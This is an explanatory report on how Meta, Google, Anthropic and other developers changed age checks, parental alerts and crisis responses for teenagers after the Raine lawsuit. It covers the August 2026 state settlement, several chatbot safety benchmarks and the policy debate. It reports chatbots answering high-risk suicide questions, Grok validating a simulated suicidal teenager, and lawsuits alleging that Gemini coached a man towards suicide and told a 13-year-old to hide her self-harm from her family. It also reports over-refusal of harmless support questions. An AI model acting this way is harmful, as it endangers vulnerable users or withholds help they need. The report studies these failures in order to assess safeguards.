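Human review should catch some of the software's false alarms, but it takes time, which matters when a teenager is in immediate danger. It also cannot help with conversations the software fails to flag. Meta gave no figures for how many conversations the software misses or how long a review takes. The Youth AI Safety Institute had difficulty triggering ChatGPT's parental alerts, which shows that the existence of such a system is poor evidence that it works.

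Meta said it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that a user of any age may be at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and reported more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025.

Meta also asked more than 75 mental health clinicians to review Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. It is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge teenagers' feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. This is a softer approach than in September 2025, when Meta chose to block the subject. The review added some of the clinical expertise that McBain had called for, though Meta ran it and reported the results itself.

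Since the July changes, Meta AI also declines a wider range of prompts if parents choose Instagram's stricter Limited Content setting. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta brought that setting and the list of topics to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Until then, a teenager could avoid both by using the assistant in that app. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the release as global.

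Meta does not appear to have reopened AI characters to teenagers by early December 2026. Two of the three controls from October 2025, the off switch and the blocking of single characters, therefore have no effect until teenagers can use the characters again.

### The August 2026 settlement

In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, entered the main agreement as a consent judgment on 26 August, so a court can enforce it. Meta denied liability.

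The settlement has little to do with chatbots. The states sued in October 2023 over features they said kept young people on Facebook and Instagram, and over the collection of data from children under 13. The main remedies are a default two-hour daily limit, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours. Neither Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) nor the more detailed account by PPC Land (2026) lists any rule about how chatbots may talk to teenagers.

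The agreement does mention AI chatbots in one definition. Some of its terms become stricter if rival platforms adopt similar limits, and the definition excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots from counting as new rivals. It does not exempt Meta's own chatbots from any of the agreement's terms. The two-hour daily limit may leave a more important gap because it excludes time spent messaging. If Meta treats a chat with its assistant as messaging, a teenager could keep talking to it after the two hours run out.

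The terms on age assurance could matter more for AI. Meta must apply at least one method to every user covered by the agreement within a year, and an accredited outside tester must check each method annually. For methods that Meta builds itself, the agreement limits how many teenagers may pass as adults:

| Age of user | Limit within one year | Limit within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 7 per cent | 5 per cent |
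| 16 to 17 | 14 per cent | 10 per cent |

Meta's pause on characters also depends on identifying teenagers who claim to be adults. If Meta uses the same system for the pause, it could meet the first-year target while about one in seven users aged 16 or 17 still had access to the characters. The target would still be an enforceable standard with outside testing, which Meta's chatbot measures otherwise lack.

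The states may turn to AI chatbots next. The settlement preserves claims from investigations that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, listed in a letter on 25 August. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of the investigations concern AI. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026).

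New Mexico had already won a jury verdict against Meta in its own case. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the national settlement did not go as far as what his state had secured (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

### Links to the Raine case

Meta did not cite the Raine case when it announced its parental controls or the pause, and Mosseri and Wang named no lawsuit. The association between Meta's changes and the case comes mainly from press coverage such as Claims Journal's report, which covered Meta's September limits alongside OpenAI's parental controls and the Raines' suit.

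Meta was already changing its rules on romantic conversations before 26 August 2025. It had deleted the worst passages by the time Reuters published them, and Stone said at the time that the company was still revising the document. The Reuters report and the attorneys general's letter are enough to explain this part of the September announcement without the Raine case.

The Reuters report explains the limits on discussing suicide and self-harm less well, because it focused on other subjects. These limits were public a week after the Raines sued, so the lawsuit may well have prompted or hastened them. But Meta also had other reasons to act, because Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and the attorneys general's letter had already drawn attention to the same danger.

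The option to turn off AI characters and the later pause are less closely connected to the Raines' lawsuit, because their son was not using an AI character. The approaching trials and criticism of Meta's own characters are better explanations for these measures.

Alerts to parents come closest to what the Raines asked for. OpenAI introduced them first, and Meta followed in July 2026. The case may have influenced Meta indirectly, by pushing OpenAI to introduce alerts that competitors then felt pressure to match. Meta, however, presented its alerts as an extension of Instagram's search alerts, which it had announced while facing two trials of its own.

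## Age checks and crisis responses at Google, Anthropic and other developers

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study led by Ryan McBain of RAND on how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answered questions about suicide. The study is a useful record of how the chatbots behaved before the lawsuit, although all the models it tested are now out of date.

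### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

McBain's team used 30 hypothetical questions that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk, from very low to very high (HealthDay, 2025). For example, a question about which US state has the highest suicide rate carried little risk. In October 2024 the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times per model, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. They then checked whether each of the 9,000 responses answered the question directly.

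No chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those extremes, ChatGPT barely distinguished between high-risk questions, which it answered directly 78 per cent of the time, and low-risk questions, which it answered directly 73 per cent of the time. It was also reluctant to answer harmless questions about where to find support online. Gemini was less likely to answer directly at any level of risk, which avoids some dangerous answers but also withholds useful ones.

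*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review, found a similar pattern across four studies, including McBain's. Chatbots did adequately when suicide risk was very low or very high, but poorly when it was in between.

The RAND study is less informative about a case like Adam Raine's. The researchers asked isolated questions, while he talked to ChatGPT for months. They also reached the models through cloud services for developers, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps.

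Newer tests use whole conversations. *DistressBench* (2026), published in October, tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. The most common failure was an incomplete response. Even when a model fully recognised the crisis, 35.3 per cent of the time it missed at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Models scored lower on conversations with several turns (68.5 per cent) than on single messages (74.2 per cent).

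The most relevant test for teenagers is *SAFE-Teen* (November 2026), which simulates adolescents who differ in how much they disclose and whether they accept help. Chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the applicable safety criteria. When the researchers added a prompt that took account of teenage users, the rate fell to 24.9 per cent, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time. The lower failure rate gives companies a reason to identify teenagers, since they can apply such a prompt only to users they know or suspect are young.

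Newer models are not always safer, so a company that passes a safety test has to repeat it with each new model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared general chatbots with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave harmful responses 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 29 per cent for GPT-5.2.

### Google

Children under 13 can use Gemini only if a parent turns it on through Family Link, Google's parental control app, according to Google's help pages. In most countries, children can manage their own accounts from 13, and Google automatically applies extra protections to Gemini for users aged 13 to 17.

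Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* describes the teen version of Gemini as essentially the adult product with added filters. The reviewers found no difference between Gemini's responses to younger and older teenagers, although a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old may need quite different help.

Google had used age prediction in Europe since 2020, five years before the Raine lawsuit. *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents* announced a US test in February 2025. On 30 July, four weeks before the Raines sued, Google said it would start with a small set of US users. Brooks (2025) writes in *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* that the software estimates whether someone is under 18 from information already linked to their account, such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch.

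If the software flags a user, Google notifies them and changes their settings. For example, it turns off personalised advertising and blocks adult apps in its Play store. An adult can reverse the changes by uploading a selfie or a photo of a government identity document. Brooks's examples did not include Gemini, but in February Google had listed safeguards in its generative AI products among its protections for minors.

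The main change to Gemini's crisis response came on 7 April 2026, when *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a "one-touch" interface. It appears when Gemini recognises a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, and lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This addresses the kind of weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted in ChatGPT, but only if Gemini recognises the crisis.

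Jones Bell and Richardson also described existing protections that stop Gemini from acting as a minor's companion, claiming to be human, or simulating intimacy. OpenAI adopted similar rules for teenagers in August 2026.

Parents have fewer options with Gemini than with ChatGPT. They can only allow it or block it, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*. In November 2026, Oberoi found signs that Google was developing daily time limits. A few days later, Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported text in Google's Android app telling children that Gemini would notify a parent if it detected chats about hurting themselves. Google had released neither feature and may never do so.

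Schenck worried that the warning might discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot at all. The same objection applies to OpenAI's and Meta's alerts. Secret alerts would avoid this problem at first, but a teenager who discovered them might lose trust in both the chatbot and the parent.

A lawsuit filed against Google on 4 November 2026 concerns a 13-year-old girl who, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, began using AI Mode, a Gemini-powered part of Google Search, on a school laptop in December 2025. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), they allege that over several months AI Mode encouraged her to hide her distress and self-harm from her family, and that nobody at home or school received an alert. The conversations began before Google introduced its April interface, but the allegations suggest that controls on the Gemini app may not cover the same model in a search engine.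 Oberoi could not tell whether the planned time limits would cover it.

There is little evidence that the Raine case drove Google's changes. The company announced its US age prediction six months before the Raines sued. A later lawsuit better explains its crisis update. In March 2026, the family of a 36-year-old man who died in Florida sued Google, alleging that Gemini had coached him towards suicide. Google said Gemini had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but promised to improve its safeguards. The update followed a month later. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* noted that it did not mention any lawsuit.

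Google was also under pressure from the FTC inquiry and from the suits against Character.AI, in which it was a defendant. If Google releases the parental alerts, they would be closer to what the Raines asked for, but Google would be following both OpenAI and Meta.

### Anthropic

Anthropic does not offer a teen version of Claude. Users of its consumer app must be at least 18 and must confirm this when they sign up. In a statement on user well-being from late 2025, Anthropic said its software flagged users who revealed in a conversation that they were under 18. The company then reviewed each case and disabled accounts it confirmed belonged to minors. It was also developing software to detect subtler signs of age.

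By May 2026 Anthropic had made users more responsible for proving their age. *Age assurance on Claude* says that Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and lets their owners show that they are adults through Yoti, an outside age verification company. Users can take a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age, upload an identity document or use Yoti's app. If they pass, Anthropic restores the account.

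The age limit applies only to Anthropic's own consumer services. Other companies that build products on Claude are responsible for the risks of those products, so a teenager who cannot open a Claude account may still talk to the model through another company's app.

An outright age limit also means that teenagers who get past it receive the adult product, with no linked parent account. If Anthropic disables a distressed teenager's account, it protects them from later bad answers but cuts them off from Claude's referrals to help.

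Some of those referrals come from a separate program that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When it finds them, Claude's app shows a banner directing the user to a helpline. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts.

Anthropic's late-2025 statement included results from its own tests. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately to situations involving suicide or self-harm:

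| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations from older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

In the last test, Anthropic gave each new model conversations that an older Claude model had sometimes handled badly and measured whether the new model could recover. Users had shared these conversations through the app's feedback button.

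The models' safety scores are nearly the same on single messages but differ widely in longer conversations. The Raine complaint describes a similar gap between GPT-4o's scores on single prompts and on longer dialogues. The two companies used different tests, so their figures can't be compared to determine which chatbot was safer. However, they show that a high score on single messages is weak evidence of how safe a chatbot will be in the long conversations that worry the families.

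Anthropic's figures have other limits. The company designed the tests itself. It ran them without the standing instructions Claude normally receives in the app, so real users may have had better responses. An "inappropriate" answer can also be overbearing rather than dangerous.

Outside testing supports part of Anthropic's account. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. It found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. Even so, Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to help.

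Anthropic's statement does not mention Adam Raine. In it, the company says it began testing Claude for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in 2022, before the lawsuit. It does not say when it began building the crisis banner or its age detection.

Some of the later work more closely matches California's SB 243. Anthropic has published a suicide and self-harm protocol of the kind the law requires, covering detection, referrals and evidence-based methods. The document is undated and does not cite the law, so the connection is an inference. Anthropic had also received the attorneys general's letter but was not part of the FTC inquiry. The Raine case may have made this work more urgent, but Anthropic's own account does not single it out.

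### xAI, Snap, Microsoft and Replika

The legal pressure on other developers varies. The FTC inquiry covers Snap and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, but not Microsoft. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots such as Replika. Companies might change their products because of this pressure, but the pressure is not evidence that they did.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with simulated users, including a suicidal teenage girl. Claude and GPT-5.5 asked about suicidal intent in their first responses. Grok gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts.

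A test that counted only hotline referrals would have missed this. The study also found high-intensity harm from Claude, at a rate of 8 to 12 per cent, and from GPT-5.5, at 10 to 23 per cent.

### The errors and privacy cost of age prediction

Age-prediction software can miss a minor or mistake an adult for one. A service with one million users might have 100,000 minors, or 10 per cent, which is roughly the share of Character.AI's US accounts with a declared age under 18. If the software missed 10 per cent of those minors and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 900,000 adults, it would miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults.

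The company could make the software more cautious, so that it misses only 5 per cent of minors but wrongly flags 15 per cent of adults. The table compares these two settings with a third case, a service for adults where 2 per cent of users are minors. All the error rates are illustrative.

| Minors among users | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
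| 10% | 10,000 (10%) | 45,000 (5%) | 33% |
| 10% | 5,000 (5%) | 135,000 (15%) | 59% |
| 2% | 2,000 (10%) | 49,000 (5%) | 73% |

The more cautious setting protects another 5,000 minors but also restricts another 90,000 adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people the software flags. Google turns off some features for adults it flags until they correct their age, while Anthropic cuts off their access to Claude. Anthropic's problem may also be closer to the third case, where most of the people flagged are adults even though the software is no less accurate.

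Adults mistaken for minors have to give up some privacy to correct the error. Anthropic says Yoti deletes users' selfies and documents as soon as it has checked their age, and tells Anthropic only whether they passed. From 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed a separate, more intrusive identity check, in which the company could ask some users with flagged accounts for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

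Anthropic said its age check would affect few people and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts. It uses Persona, which also checks ages for Character.AI. Users have criticized Persona's data retention policies.

The universal verification that the Raines want would require all 900,000 adults in the first example to prove their age, instead of the 45,000 at most who would need to do so to correct a mistake. In *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*, Google's Kroeber-Riel (2025) argued that universal checks would endanger privacy, exclude people without identity documents and give companies an excuse to neglect other safeguards. Google has a commercial interest in avoiding such checks, but the privacy risk and the exclusion of people without documents are still real problems.

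Age prediction also intrudes on privacy. Google says it collects no additional data for this purpose, but the software still has to analyse what people search for and watch, and those people include adults who never asked for an age check.

### Voluntary measures, bans and a duty of care

Most of the measures at Google and Anthropic are voluntary, so the companies could weaken them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. The advocacy group wants the law to require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, run safety evaluations and publish the results. Families could then rely on that duty in court.

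To show that voluntary promises are fragile, the group cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The group also argues that a legal duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. This argument is less convincing, because OpenAI's public admission a year earlier shows that it already knew about this type of risk. A duty of care would matter more because it would make releasing a product before fixing the problem costly.

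The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, is more worried about overregulation. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users and chatbot bans for all minors, arguing that these policies copy failed approaches to social media and cut children off from useful tools. Nearly 100 chatbot bills are before state legislatures, so companies could also face conflicting rules.

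Ambrose's alternative to age checks is a "child flag" that parents could set once on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to hand over documents, and chatbots would not have to collect more personal information. But the flag is optional, so it would not protect children whose parents never set it. Parental controls at OpenAI and Meta have the same weakness.

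The two positions overlap more than the argument over bans suggests. Ambrose accepts that recent deaths show a need for effective rules and wants policymakers to specifically address children's conversations about suicide. A duty of care would not necessarily require a ban or universal age verification. They disagree more deeply about product design. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to be legally responsible for features such as memory and human-like personalities, whereas Ambrose would rely more on parents and industry standards and warns against scapegoating sycophancy.

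Both sides also have to consider that teenagers may move to less guarded apps. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the popularity of companion chatbots that allow romantic or sexual roleplay. That popularity shows demand for such products, but not that teenagers turned to them because Character.AI or another company had shut them out. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers before and after a restriction.

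If many teens move to other apps, one company's voluntary ban could leave some of them worse off. A legal duty on every developer would reduce that risk if regulators could enforce it against small and foreign apps as well as the companies that already publish their safety policies.
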